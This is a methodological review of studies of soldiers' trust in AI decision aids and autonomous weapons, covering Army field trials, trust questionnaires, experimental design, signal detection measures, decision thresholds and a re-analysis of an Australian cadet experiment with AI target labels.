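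For the Army study *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) collected 503 completed copies of an older, widely used 12-question trust scale from 91 people who had worked with software agents to identify targets in six simulation experiments. Two factors explained most of the variation in the answers. The five questions about distrust had loadings of 0.70 to 0.84 on one factor. Six of the seven questions about trust had loadings of 0.83 to 0.88 on the other, and the seventh, about familiarity with the system, had a loading of 0.62. The questions grouped as intended, although trust and distrust turned out to be partly separate attitudes rather than two ends of one scale.

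The Armaments Center's questionnaire produced four factors, and they were harder to make sense of. The researchers interpreted them as follows:

- whether the device works and follows the mission plan
- whether it is negligent or dangerous
- how it compares with a soldier
- a group of positive questions about trust, which had negative loadings

A trust questionnaire can reasonably have several factors, since people may trust a drone's aim but not its safety. The comparison with a soldier is also unsurprising, because the researchers had asked soldiers to compare the AI with a battle buddy. But if the questionnaire measured trust cleanly, the positive questions about trust should have grouped with the other favourable opinions. Instead, they formed a separate group, and its direction was the opposite of what was expected. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not be a clear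 measure of trust. They suspected that the problem was partly due to a few confusing questions, including double-barrelled ones, which ask about two things at once. For instance, a soldier who thinks a robot is accurate but dangerous has no good answer to the statement "the robot is accurate and safe".

The negative loadings may be less strange than the researchers thought, because an analyst can reverse the sign of every loading on a factor without changing how well the factor explains the answers. The more serious puzzle is why these questions split off from the others, and nobody outside the laboratory can work that out unless the loadings are published.

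The data may also have been too sparse and too varied to give a stable result. The analysis drew on the force-on-force exercise, the integration event and the virtual environment, which had 67 participants in total. Some of these soldiers filled in the questionnaire several times, and answers from one person tend to resemble each other. Wright and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis with only one questionnaire per person, and found the same two factors. Mezzacappa and colleagues do not say whether they did anything similar. Their soldiers also rated different systems, including a flying drone, a walking robot and mission-planning software, so some of the factors could reflect differences between the systems.

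If a researcher adds up all the answers, a soldier who thinks that a drone works very well but is dangerous to stand near could get the same total as one who has no strong opinion about it. An engineer would need to do different things to win over each soldier. The laboratory plans to use what it learned to improve the questionnaire, but until it does, a change in the total score would be hard to interpret, even in a well-designed experiment.

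### Live fire and broken drones

At the live-fire event, 18 soldiers trained with a lethal drone and used it to drop training rounds on fixed targets. The researchers assigned them to three groups, in which the drone performed with different levels of success. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. Six other soldiers trained with an armed quadruped. It was supposed to fire live rounds at fixed targets after some practice, but it malfunctioned, and only four soldiers managed to adjust its sights and complete a round of practice.

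Soldiers who said in the opinion questionnaires that they worried about malfunctions evidently had reason to. Watching soldiers use the equipment shows what their opinions could not, because a researcher on the range can see what broke, what the operator was doing just before, and how the others reacted, for example whether they stood further back or asked to stop.

The researchers called the breakdown of all three drones an important data point on soldiers' trust in the weapon, but it is hard to interpret. If a soldier's trust rating fell from 4 out of 5 after training to 2 after the drone broke, for example, he might have lost faith in its motors and frame, its software, or the idea of a weapon that acts on its own. Everyone who used the drone experienced its software and fragile hardware together, so the ratings do not separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of reliability. Separating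 them would require some soldiers to use an equally fragile drone that a person flies by hand, or a sturdier drone with the same software.

In the experiment by Wright and colleagues, twenty people classified possible threats with the help of a software agent that gave different amounts of explanation. In all four conditions, participants who thought the agent made more mistakes also rated it lower on the trust questions. If soldiers respond to drones in the same way, a weapon that keeps breaking down will get low trust ratings however autonomous it is.

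Comparing the three groups at the live-fire event might have helped show how performance affects trust, but Mezzacappa and colleagues do not say whether they arranged the differences in performance or assigned soldiers to the groups at random. Even if they did both, each group would have had only about six of the 18 people. The researchers also do not describe how autonomous the drone was. Dropping a practice round on a stationary target requires no judgement about who is an enemy, and if a soldier chose the target, the drone was at most a semi-autonomous weapon that day.

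### Robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson

An earlier Army study did publish its numbers, but its results were just as hard to separate from the effects of unreliable equipment. In the summer of 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson in Colorado spent about a month testing armed robotic vehicles. Soldiers in each modified Bradley fighting vehicle controlled two robotic vehicles built on the chassis of an old armoured personnel carrier. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) report the results in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*.

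Twelve soldiers from one platoon took part. Four crewed the two control vehicles, and the other eight worked as operators and gunners for the four robotic vehicles. They trained first in a simulation and then on the real machines. The robotic vehicles could do some driving by themselves, but the crews had to identify and engage the targets. The study therefore cannot show how soldiers would behave around a weapon that decides when to fire.

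Evaluators scored each robotic vehicle's crew on seven live-fire engagements, each worth 100 points, with 70 needed to qualify. Two crews qualified on all seven, with totals of 685 and 689. (The published total for the better crew is 684, but its seven scores add up to 689, which also fits the published average.) Another crew scored 0 on its first engagement and 100 on each of the other six. The least experienced crew qualified on only three and finished with 299, because it was slow to identify and destroy targets. The four crews qualified on 23 of 28 engagements.

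The same soldiers gave the vehicles low ratings for trust. On a scale from 1 to 7, operators of the robotic vehicles rated them on average 1.57 for trustworthiness, 1.86 for safety and 1.43 for autonomous capability. Gunners gave higher ratings of 3.50, 3.67 and 2.00, but every average was below the neutral score of 4. Operators also rated their trust in the cameras and other systems that showed their surroundings at about 26 out of 100, compared with 51 for gunners. Opinions varied widely within each group, and the groups were very small. The averages for the robotic vehicles are consistent with seven sets of answers from operators and six from gunners. Those crews had only eight people, so some soldiers probably answered more than once.

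Brewer and colleagues found that the soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to take up the new technology, even after substantial training. The soldiers' good scores therefore show that they could shoot well with the vehicles, but are little evidence of whether the autonomy helped. Their reluctance to use the autonomy is also weak evidence of algorithm aversion. The vehicles were limited to low speeds when driving themselves, partly for safety, so soldiers may have driven by hand to arrive sooner. The displays also had technical problems.

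Army leaders were more enthusiastic. The U.S. Army's *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* reports that the general in charge called the vehicles' ability to identify enemy positions "exceptional", although he wanted better precision. Roque (2020) reported that he also declared the experiment a complete success because the Army had learned from it. He could be pleased with a prototype that failed in informative ways, but the crews needed the screens in their control vehicles to work.

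In discussions after the exercises, soldiers said they worried about safety and reliability, and that the systems did not always make clear what had gone wrong when they failed. These explanations are useful, but the study could not test them because no crew repeated the course in an ordinary vehicle, with the self-driving function removed, or with displays that worked.

Brewer and colleagues also transcribed four of the gunnery runs and counted the kinds of words the crews used. Words about perception, such as "look" and "saw", made up about 6–8% of most runs but only about 4% of the run with the lowest score. The researchers suggested that such words might indicate how well a team is working, and perhaps how much its members trust each other, but four transcripts are far too few to establish that. A crew that has spotted a target will naturally talk about seeing it, so the words may be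 a result of good performance rather than a sign of trust.

The gunners rated the vehicle's self-driving ability poorly even though they never used it. Brewer and colleagues suspect that they picked up this view from the operators sitting with them. If so, a soldier's distrust may come from a crewmate's bad experience with the vehicle rather than his own. Researchers who test soldiers one at a time would miss this influence, and those who survey a whole platoon may be counting one person's opinion several times.

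The U.S. Army's *research suggests soldiers ai are trusting one another* describes a way to study such vehicles without their breakdowns. For a related project called Wingman, researchers ran the real vehicle's driving and weapon software in a laboratory simulation of a gunnery task. Cadets helped design the study and ran the trials. Combining this software with the Armaments Center's virtual environment, which took its terrain and mistakes from exercises, would let soldiers encounter a weapon's real decisions in a realistic fight, while researchers controlled when the hardware broke down.

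## What experimental control adds to a survey

When the Armaments Center asked soldiers how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its output, their answers averaged 70–80%. An experimenter would instead have them make the decision. For example, a soldier's screen shows a figure at the edge of a wood, labelled "hostile, 70%", and the soldier either authorises an engagement or holds fire. After a couple of hundred such decisions, half under a "weapons tight" order and half under "weapons free", the researcher can estimate the confidence at which each soldier starts to fire and how much the order changes that threshold.

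This experiment is hypothetical and its numbers are illustrative. The soldier makes the final decision, so the AI is a decision-support system, but a small change would make the experiment a test of how people supervise an autonomous weapon.

### Random assignment and factorial designs

In a between-person comparison, the researcher randomly assigns half the soldiers to work under weapons tight and half under weapons free. The researcher should randomise individual soldiers rather than platoons. With only one platoon under each order, a difference between them could come from the orders, from a cautious lieutenant, or from one soldier's loud complaints about the AI. Randomising whole platoons works only with many platoons.

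A researcher can also use a factorial design, which varies two things at once by testing every combination of them. With two orders, weapons tight and weapons free, and two AIs, one right 95% of the time and the other 80%, there are four conditions. The researcher learns what difference the orders make, what difference reliability makes, and whether the effect of one depends on the other. Soldiers might demand more confidence from the less reliable AI under weapons tight but not under weapons free. Statisticians call this an interaction, and two separate experiments, one on orders and one on reliability, would not reveal it.

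*Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* reports an experiment in which 28 soldiers looked for simulated human targets in a virtual environment, with and without an aid that picked them out. The researchers varied the light (day or night) and whether the aid was better at finding hostile or friendly figures. The aid improved detection, especially when the task was difficult, so testing it only in easy conditions would have underestimated its benefit.

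### Testing the same soldier twice

Some soldiers are much more cautious than others, and in a between-person comparison these differences can hide the effect of the orders. In a within-person comparison, each soldier works under both orders, so his usual caution affects both conditions equally. The drawback is carry-over, in which what a soldier does and sees in one condition can change how he behaves in the next.

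The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the soldiers start with weapons tight and half with weapons free. This evens out the effects of practice and fatigue, but not carry-over that is stronger in one direction. If soldiers who start under weapons free keep firing readily after the order changes, while those who start under weapons tight adjust at once, the average would understate the effect of the orders. To check for this, the researcher can compare the two groups using only the first half of each session, before the orders change.

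Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, combined both kinds of comparison. Seventy people from a Canadian university looked for mines in sonar images with the help of an automated aid. Each person used the aid at two settings, in counterbalanced order. The aid gave a false alarm on 12% of the images without a mine at one setting and on 24% at the other. The researchers adjusted its miss rate so that it was right 83% of the time at both. They also chose at random which participants to tell the false-alarm rate. People who were not told reported mines more readily when the aid gave more false alarms, while those who were told hardly changed.

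Participants got better at finding mines with practice, and the researchers could easily have credited the aid for the improvement. Participants were 70% accurate in their first block without the aid and 81–82% accurate with it, but they scored 84% in another unaided block later in the session.

The experiment in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) had a weaker safeguard against practice effects. In this US Army-funded study, 140 civilians searched pictures of grassland for tanks, helped by icons that hovered over suspected targets. Each person used six versions of the aid, which marked between 25% and 100% of the possible targets correctly. For one randomly chosen group, the aid's errors were all missed tanks, and for the other they were all false alarms, with tank icons over houses. The researchers told participants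 to "reset their trust" before each version, but this instruction couldn't make them forget bad experiences with earlier versions.

Everyone did the unaided scenes first, so practice might explain some of the improvement with the aid. But people whose aid marked houses missed more tanks than they had without it, which practice cannot explain. Fatigue is also unlikely to explain it, because the group whose aid missed tanks had an equally long session and did not get worse.

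Soldiers will use a real system for months, so researchers may want to measure carry-over instead of removing it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people decide, more than half of them medical. Only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring four effects, which are easiest to see with illustrative numbers. After a month, four groups of soldiers identify vehicles with this accuracy:

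| Group | Correct |
|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 70% |
| Has the AI for the first time today | 80% |
| Has had the AI all month | 74% |
| Had the AI all month and lost it today | 66% |

The immediate effect of the AI is a gain of 10 points. Habituation reduces this by 6, perhaps because soldiers have stopped checking the labels or have started ignoring them, so the overall gain is 4. Soldiers who lost the AI do 4 points worse than those who never had it, which Wang and Baiocchi call a skilling effect (here, a loss of skill). A similar loss could matter for an autonomous weapon if an operator has to take over from a failed turret after months of watching it shoot down drones.

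Many researchers randomly choose, for each decision, whether to show the AI's advice. Wang and Baiocchi show that this biases the estimated effect of the advice if past use changes behaviour, because the "unaided" decisions come from people who had the AI's help a minute ago, and the aided ones come from people who have had it only part of the time. They propose a design in which some people always have the AI, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. This divides participants among many groups, so a researcher with few soldiers may do better to give half of them the AI throughout and measure only the overall effect.

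### What to vary and what to record

Researchers could vary many things about the system, the task and the orders:

- **Reliability:** the AI is right 95% of the time, or 80%.
- **Displayed confidence:** the label reads 60%, 75% or 90%, or gives no figure.
- **Explanation:** the AI highlights the rifle that led to the label, or gives only the label.
- **Time pressure:** the soldier has three seconds to decide, or thirty.
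- **Workload:** the soldier watches one video feed, or four feeds while answering the radio.
- **Level of autonomy:** the weapon waits for permission, or fires after ten seconds unless the soldier stops it.
- **Rules of engagement:** weapons tight or weapons free.

Changing only one factor in an experiment is harder than it looks. An explanation takes time to read, for instance, so adding one also adds time pressure. A researcher who makes an AI less reliable has to choose whether it misses more enemies or raises more false alarms, and Monfort and colleagues found that the two kinds of error had very different effects.

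No single measure captures how soldiers respond, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Whether the soldier authorises fire or accepts a label | Why, and whether he would have done the same without the AI |
| Response time | How long the soldier takes | Whether a slow soldier is checking the target, hesitating or distracted |
| Interventions | Whether and when the soldier stops the weapon | Whether a soldier who didn't stop it trusted it or wasn't watching |
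| Gaze | Where the soldier looks | Whether he took in what he saw |
| Physiology | Heart rate, sweating, breathing, brain activity | Whether distrust, workload or fear caused the change |
| Questionnaires | What the soldier says he thinks | What he does, and how his trust changes between questions |

Questionnaires can miss large changes in behaviour. In Monfort and colleagues' tank search, people whose aid gave false alarms were more than four times as likely to miss targets as people whose aid missed tanks, yet the two groups reported trusting their aids about equally. Knocton and colleagues found no difference in reported trust between their two false-alarm rates, even though the rate changed how readily uninformed people reported a mine.

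Physiological sensors can monitor a person continuously without interrupting the task. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) tested them on 12 people who supervised a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. Participants could review the system's classifications or leave them alone, which is closer to supervising an autonomous weapon than the task in most experiments, although the system fired no weapons. Over four days they worked with four versions of the system, which differed in accuracy (67% or 84%) and writing style (terse or natural language). Sensors monitored their hearts, breathing, skin, eyes and brains, using two methods for the brain, and participants rated their trust every 45 seconds.

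The researchers fitted a statistical model to most of the 2,304 ratings, and it accounted for about 64% of the variation in the rest. But the remaining ratings came from the same people on the same days, and the model's predictions were worse for people whose data had not been used to fit it. The model also used around 320 predictors, including answers to personality questionnaires, and some participants gave consistently high or low ratings. Some of its accuracy may therefore reflect lasting differences between people rather than changes in trust.

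Rindfuss and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate trust from workload in the measures of how people divided their attention, and that nobody could realistically wear all six sensors on an operation. A more basic limit is that the model predicts what people would say about their trust, so even a perfect version would not predict whether those people would stop the weapon in time.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

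Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right ones that the person refuses.

Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. One soldier accepts 72 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, so his under-reliance is 10% and his over-reliance is 50%. Another accepts all 80 right ones and only 2 wrong ones, so her under-reliance is zero and her over-reliance is 10%. Both agreed with the AI 82 times, so a researcher who counted only agreement would think they relied on it equally well.

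A soldier who has already recognised a tank will agree with the AI's label "tank" whether or not he trusts the AI, so his agreement alone doesn't show that he relied on it. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 dealt with this by asking participants for a decision, showing them the advice, and then letting them decide again. Researchers can then count how often right advice corrected a mistake and how often participants kept a correct decision despite wrong advice.

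*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two other measures, both of which require people to give an answer before they see the AI's. The switch fraction is how often people change their answer to match the AI's. The weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI's answer, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a soldier first thinks there is a 40% chance that a figure is hostile, the AI reports 80%, and he settles on 60%, the weight of advice is 0.5. Neither measure shows whether he was right to change his answer.

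Asking for a first decision may also change the result, because people who have committed to an answer might think harder about the advice or defend their answer more stubbornly. In combat, the label would probably be on the screen from the start. For data without first decisions, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared people who saw the advice with a control group who did not. This avoids the problem, but it shows how the group responds to advice, not what any one soldier would have done alone.

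A researcher studying an autonomous weapon could count the share of its wrong engagements that a soldier fails to stop and the share of right ones that he stops. But a good weapon makes few mistakes. If it makes 5 in 250 engagements, the researcher has only five chances to see whether each soldier intervenes when the weapon is wrong. With more mistakes, the researcher could measure more precisely how often soldiers miss them, but the soldiers would also become more wary.

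### Separating skill from willingness to fire

Signal detection theory is a way to separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they act. In the example, a hit is firing at an enemy and a false alarm is firing at anyone else. A soldier's ability to tell them apart is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), and his caution is c, the criterion:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

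The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(10%) is −1.282. A higher d′ means the soldier is better at distinguishing enemies from non-enemies. A negative c means he leans towards firing, and a positive c means he leans towards holding fire.

A soldier who fires at 90% of enemies and 30% of everyone else has a d′ of 1.282 + 0.524, or about 1.81. A soldier who fires at 70% of enemies and 10% of everyone else has the same d′ (0.524 + 1.282), but the first soldier's criterion is about −0.38 and the second's is about +0.38. Faced with 100 enemies and 100 other people, both would make 40 mistakes, but the first would wrongly fire on 30 people and the second on 10.

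This matters when engineers compare displays. If a new display raises hits from 70% to 90%, but false alarms also rise from 10% to 30%, soldiers are shooting more without having become any better at recognising the enemy. Hits alone would make the display look like a success for lethality.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found a shift of this kind in an online experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI without getting a recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations had a lower criterion, by 0.19 to 0.34 depending on the version, so they said "yes" on less evidence. People who could explore the evidence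 without a recommendation did not differ clearly from those working alone.

Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this. But the baseline criterion was 1.16, so the recommendations made very cautious people somewhat less cautious rather than reckless. Benk and Miller also conclude that expertise does not protect against the shift, but their participants were lay people who differed in their knowledge of word puzzles. It is still unknown whether trained soldiers would resist the shift.

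*Beyond AI advice* applies the same method to advice. In cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI, accepting right advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice counts as a false alarm. d′ then measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and c measures how reluctant they are to accept any advice.

The formulas break down when a soldier makes no mistakes, because z(100%) is infinite. One correction, which appears in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials. With this correction, 20 hits out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%.

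### What a confidence threshold implies

A soldier's threshold also reveals how he weighs one mistake against another. Let p be the probability that the figure at the edge of the wood is an enemy, H the harm of engaging someone who is not, and M the harm of failing to engage someone who is. If the soldier fires, the expected harm is (1 − p) × H, because he is wrong with probability 1 − p. If he holds fire, it is p × M. Firing does less harm when (1 − p) × H is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

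act if p > H/(H + M)

If a wrong engagement and a missed one are equally bad, a soldier should fire when he is more than 50% sure that the target is an enemy. A threshold of 70% implies that a wrong engagement is about 2.3 times as bad as a missed one (0.7 divided by 0.3). At 80% it is 4 times as bad, and at 99% it is 99 times as bad. Requiring certainty implies no finite ratio, because no number of missed enemies would justify one wrong engagement.

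The surveyed soldiers' 70–80% figure was about an AI's reported confidence, and their 100% figure was about a weapon's accuracy, so applying the same reasoning to them doesn't show that some weigh a wrong engagement three times as heavily as a missed one while others give it infinite weight. Their answers are also little evidence of how the rules of engagement affect soldiers, because Mezzacappa and colleagues asked about those only in the ten-person pilot and give no separate averages for the two orders.

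Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease, because doctors can also order a test. They should do nothing below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat above the higher one. A soldier may also be able to wait or ask a drone for a second look. If the experiment leaves out this option, soldiers who would have looked again have to fire or hold, and the experiment will measure a single threshold between holding and firing instead of the two on either side of a second look.

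People also probably do not have such numbers in mind. Hamm (2015) asks whether doctors compare a patient's probability of disease with a numerical threshold. A soldier who writes "80%" on a questionnaire may be inventing the number on the spot, whereas an experiment does not require him to know it.

### Measuring the threshold from choices

In the illustrative experiment, each soldier sees 100 figures under each order, 20 at each of five levels of displayed confidence. The display is calibrated, so 14 of the 20 figures labelled "hostile, 70%" really are enemies. The researcher mixes the levels at random, counterbalances the two orders, and records how often the soldier authorises fire:

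| Displayed confidence | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Weapons tight | 0% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The threshold is the confidence at which the soldier fires half the time, which is 60% under weapons free and 80% under weapons tight. If he believes the displayed confidence, he treats a wrong engagement as 1.5 times as bad as a missed one under weapons free and 4 times as bad under weapons tight. The steepness of the rise in his firing rate shows how steady his threshold is. A soldier who fires about half the time at every confidence level has no steady threshold, regardless of what he wrote on a questionnaire. One who never fires either has a threshold above 90% or is refusing to fire at any confidence level.

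Of the 100 figures, 70 are enemies. A soldier who fired at every figure labelled 80% or more would engage 34 enemies and 6 other people. Lowering the threshold to 60% would increase those numbers to 60 enemies and 20 other people.

A soldier may set a high threshold because he believes the AI but regards a wrong engagement as very bad, or because he thinks "80%" means about 60%. The researcher can distinguish these causes by occasionally asking him for his own estimate of the chance that the figure is hostile. An engineer would respond differently to each cause, because better evidence of the AI's accuracy might persuade a soldier who doubts the number but not one who considers the risk too great.

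The researcher also has to decide whether to deduct points for mistakes. *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* reports an experiment by Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton in which participants paid attention only to how often the automation raised an alarm. The researchers suggested that the reward structure was too simple and had no explicit penalty for trusting the automation. Deducting four points for a wrong engagement and one for a missed enemy would make the penalties clear, but it would also set the best threshold at 80%. The experiment would then test how well soldiers follow the scoring, not how they weigh the harms themselves. The points should also stay the same under both orders, or the researcher will not know whether the order or the scoring changed the threshold.

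The label is also a problem under weapons free, because a soldier cannot tell from "hostile, 60%" whether anyone has identified the figure as friendly. The other 40% could be mostly the chance that the figure is a friendly soldier or mostly the chance that it is a civilian, whom the law of war protects under either order. A careful researcher would tell participants who else might be in the wood.

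To study an autonomous weapon, the researcher could keep the same figures and labels but have the weapon fire after ten seconds unless the soldier stops it. The harms have not changed, so a soldier who follows the rule should stop the weapon at the same confidence levels at which he would have withheld permission. If he withholds permission below 80% but stops the weapon only below 65%, the difference measures how much less confidence he requires when the weapon fires by default. The researcher would need to record when the soldier looked at the screen and reached for the control, because he might have disapproved of the shot but been too slow to stop it.

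### How many soldiers an experiment needs

Power is the chance that an experiment will detect a real effect. Researchers usually aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% risk of a false positive. They measure the size of an effect in standard deviations, which describe how much people typically differ. If soldiers' thresholds have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a medium effect (0.5 standard deviations) is 7.5 points.

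Detecting a medium effect between two groups takes about 64 people per group, and a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes nearly 400. In the illustrative experiment, the orders move the threshold by 20 points, or 1.33 standard deviations, so about ten people per group would be enough. A new way of displaying the AI's explanation would probably have a much smaller effect, so testing it would take far more people.

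Within-person comparisons need fewer people. With 26 soldiers, the number who used the Armaments Center's virtual environment, a researcher could detect an effect of about 0.57 by testing everyone in both conditions. With the same soldiers split into two groups of 13, the researcher could detect only an effect larger than 1.1. The 0.57 is in standard deviations of the soldiers' individual changes, so the within-person design works best when soldiers change by similar amounts. With only the 10 soldiers who answered the pilot questionnaire on weapons tight and weapons free, the same within-person design could detect only an effect of about 1.0 or more.

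Interactions take many more participants to detect. Suppose an explanation has a medium effect under weapons tight and none under weapons free. If each person were in only one of the four conditions, a researcher would need about 500 people to show that the effect depends on the order, four times as many as for a simple comparison. Hardly any army would release that many soldiers for an experiment on a display.

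Having each soldier make more decisions gives a more precise estimate of his threshold but does not replace recruiting more soldiers. Twenty-six soldiers who each make 200 decisions produce 5,200 data points, but they are only 26 people and may all come from the same unit.

Civilian researchers get larger samples partly because they can recruit almost anyone. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average, but 20 of the 22 relied on lay people or online workers, often for tasks unrelated to their expertise. A sensible compromise would be to test many displays on civilians, then test the one or two most promising on soldiers, with each soldier using both the old display and the new one.

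## Experiments on the decision to shoot

Two research teams have run experiments in which a person looks at a possible enemy, receives a machine's assessment and decides whether to fire. Their results seem to conflict. AI labels made no clear difference to Australian officer cadets, while American civilians gave up their own judgement more than half the time when a robot's answer differed from theirs, although the robot's answers were random. In both cases the AI was a decision-support system, and a person made the decision to fire.

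### Australian cadets and labelled film

The Australian work began with a 2023 pilot at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Region (2023), a Canberra news site, reported that cadets worked through scenarios with Athena AI, a commercial product that draws boxes around objects on a screen. Molloy, Huybers and colleagues (2023) warned in a poster about the pilot, *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield*, that such software sometimes fails to recognise weapons painted in unusual colours. The pilot suggested that labels had some influence on moral decisions, but the team wanted a better controlled experiment before relying on that result.

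*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment with 81 cadets in August and September 2024. Each cadet played a gunner in a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, using a remote weapon to cover soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. The cadet watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds each, moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot. The cadets had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and they were warned in the briefing that civilians in the area also carried weapons.

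In half the clips, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin and produced a rifle or a camera. In the other half, a man or a woman walked past a friendly soldier and produced a gun or a phone. The researchers counted shooting a person with a rifle or gun as correct, and not shooting a person with a camera or phone as correct. They added labels in the style of Athena AI to the film so they could control which clips had a correct label, an incorrect label or none.

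The first 54 cadets saw clear clips, and the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the clips were too easy, so they showed darkened, blurred versions to 27 other cadets. The labels still had no significant effect.

The full results are in a longer paper by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. They used logistic regression, which adds a number for each feature of a clip to a starting number and converts the total, x, into the probability of a correct decision, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For the clear cabin clips, the starting number was 0.84 and the coefficient for the object was −1.72. The researchers coded a rifle as −1 and a camera as +1, so x is 0.84 + 1.72 = 2.56 for a rifle and 0.84 − 1.72 = −0.88 for a camera. These values give probabilities of 93% for the rifle and 29% for the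 camera. The correct response to the camera was to hold fire, so cadets shot the person holding it about 71% of the time.

The same arithmetic for all the clips, with the other features held at their average, shows how often cadets fired:

| Object in hand | Clear picture | Blurred picture |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle | 93% | 82% |
| Camera | 71% | 86% |
| Gun | 96% | 98% |
| Phone | 6% | 13% |

In the blurred cabin clips, cadets were at least as likely to shoot the person with the camera as the person with the rifle, and 49% of their decisions were correct, which is about chance. They shot about as often as in the unblurred clips, even though they could no longer see what the person was holding. Blurring cut d′, the signal detection measure of their ability to tell the two apart, from about 0.9 to roughly zero. The criterion c stayed at about −1.0, which means a strong bias towards firing.

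The researchers think the camera's unusual shape explains the mistakes. They chose that camera because soldiers and software both meet unfamiliar objects in war. Results from one unusual camera don't show that cadets usually shoot photographers, but a good label could have helped most in these clips.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that cadets were correct 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot, and take this as a sign of hesitation. But the figure containing these numbers groups the clips by what the cadets did, not by what they should have done. Cadets were correct 96.1% of the times they held fire and 68.9% of the times they shot. The regression fits only this reading. So about 31% of the shots in the clear clips, and 37% in the blurred ones, hit somebody holding a camera or a phone, which suggests haste more than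 hesitation.

The paper's text also reports the effect of gender backwards. Its coefficients show that cadets decided correctly more often when the person was a man (97% versus 92% in the clear clips, and 98% versus 89% in the blurred ones).

### What the result on labels can rule out

Working out the effect of the labels takes more care, because the model describes three conditions with two coefficients. A correct label has the codes (1, 0), no label has (0, 1), and an incorrect label has (−1, −1). Going from an incorrect label to a correct one therefore changes both codes. When the researchers converted these coefficients into probabilities, they changed only one. For a person in military clothing with a rifle, in the blurred clips, the probabilities of a correct decision should be:

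| Label | As published | With both codes changed |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 87% | 87% |
| Correct | 90% | 84% |
| None | 70% | 72% |

With the right coding, cadets did slightly worse with correct labels than with incorrect ones, probably by chance. The simple percentages show the same pattern. Cadets who saw blurred clips made the correct decision 72.2% of the time with an incorrect label, 69.4% with a correct label and 66.7% with none. The paper presents these figures as results for the cabin clips alone, but their average matches the accuracy for all the blurred clips, so they almost certainly cover both kinds. If the three label conditions were equally common, the percentages correspond to 78, 75 and 72 correct decisions out of 108 each.

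A non-significant result means that chance could easily have produced a difference this large, but the true difference may still not be zero. For the clear cabin clips, the estimated advantage of a correct label over an incorrect one is 0.14 on the model's scale, with a standard error of about 0.36. (The paper gives standard errors only for the separate coefficients, so this figure is calculated as if the three conditions were equally common.) The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.85. According to the model, cadets held fire at the camera 27% of the time when the label was incorrect. With a correct label, the true figure could be from 17% to 46%, so the result does not rule out a substantial benefit. At the upper end, correct labels would have saved 19 more people in every 100.

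The experiment included too few decisions to narrow this range. If the researchers divided the clips evenly, each of the 54 cadets in the first round saw the camera once with a correct label and once with an incorrect one. With 54 decisions in each condition, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 25 percentage points or more.

One of the label coefficients also came closer to significance than the paper suggests. In the blurred cabin clips, the coefficient for having no label was −0.55 with a standard error of 0.31, a ratio of 1.8. The paper marks the effect of clothing in the clear clips as significant although its ratio is also 1.8 (−0.27 divided by 0.15). Neither ratio reaches the 1.96 required by the usual two-sided test, though both would pass a more lenient one-sided test. The evidence that cadets did worse in the blurred clips without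 labels is therefore about as strong as the evidence that clothing mattered. But incorrect labels seem to have helped as much as correct ones, perhaps because the box drew cadets' eyes to the object whatever the text said. The four models also include eight label coefficients, so one ratio of this size could easily be chance.

The analysis would also miss a change in cadets' general willingness to fire. If the presence of a label made them shoot more readily, they would make more correct decisions about rifles and fewer about cameras, and these effects could cancel out in a model of correct decisions. The researchers could check for this by modelling whether cadets shot and letting the effect of the label depend on the object.

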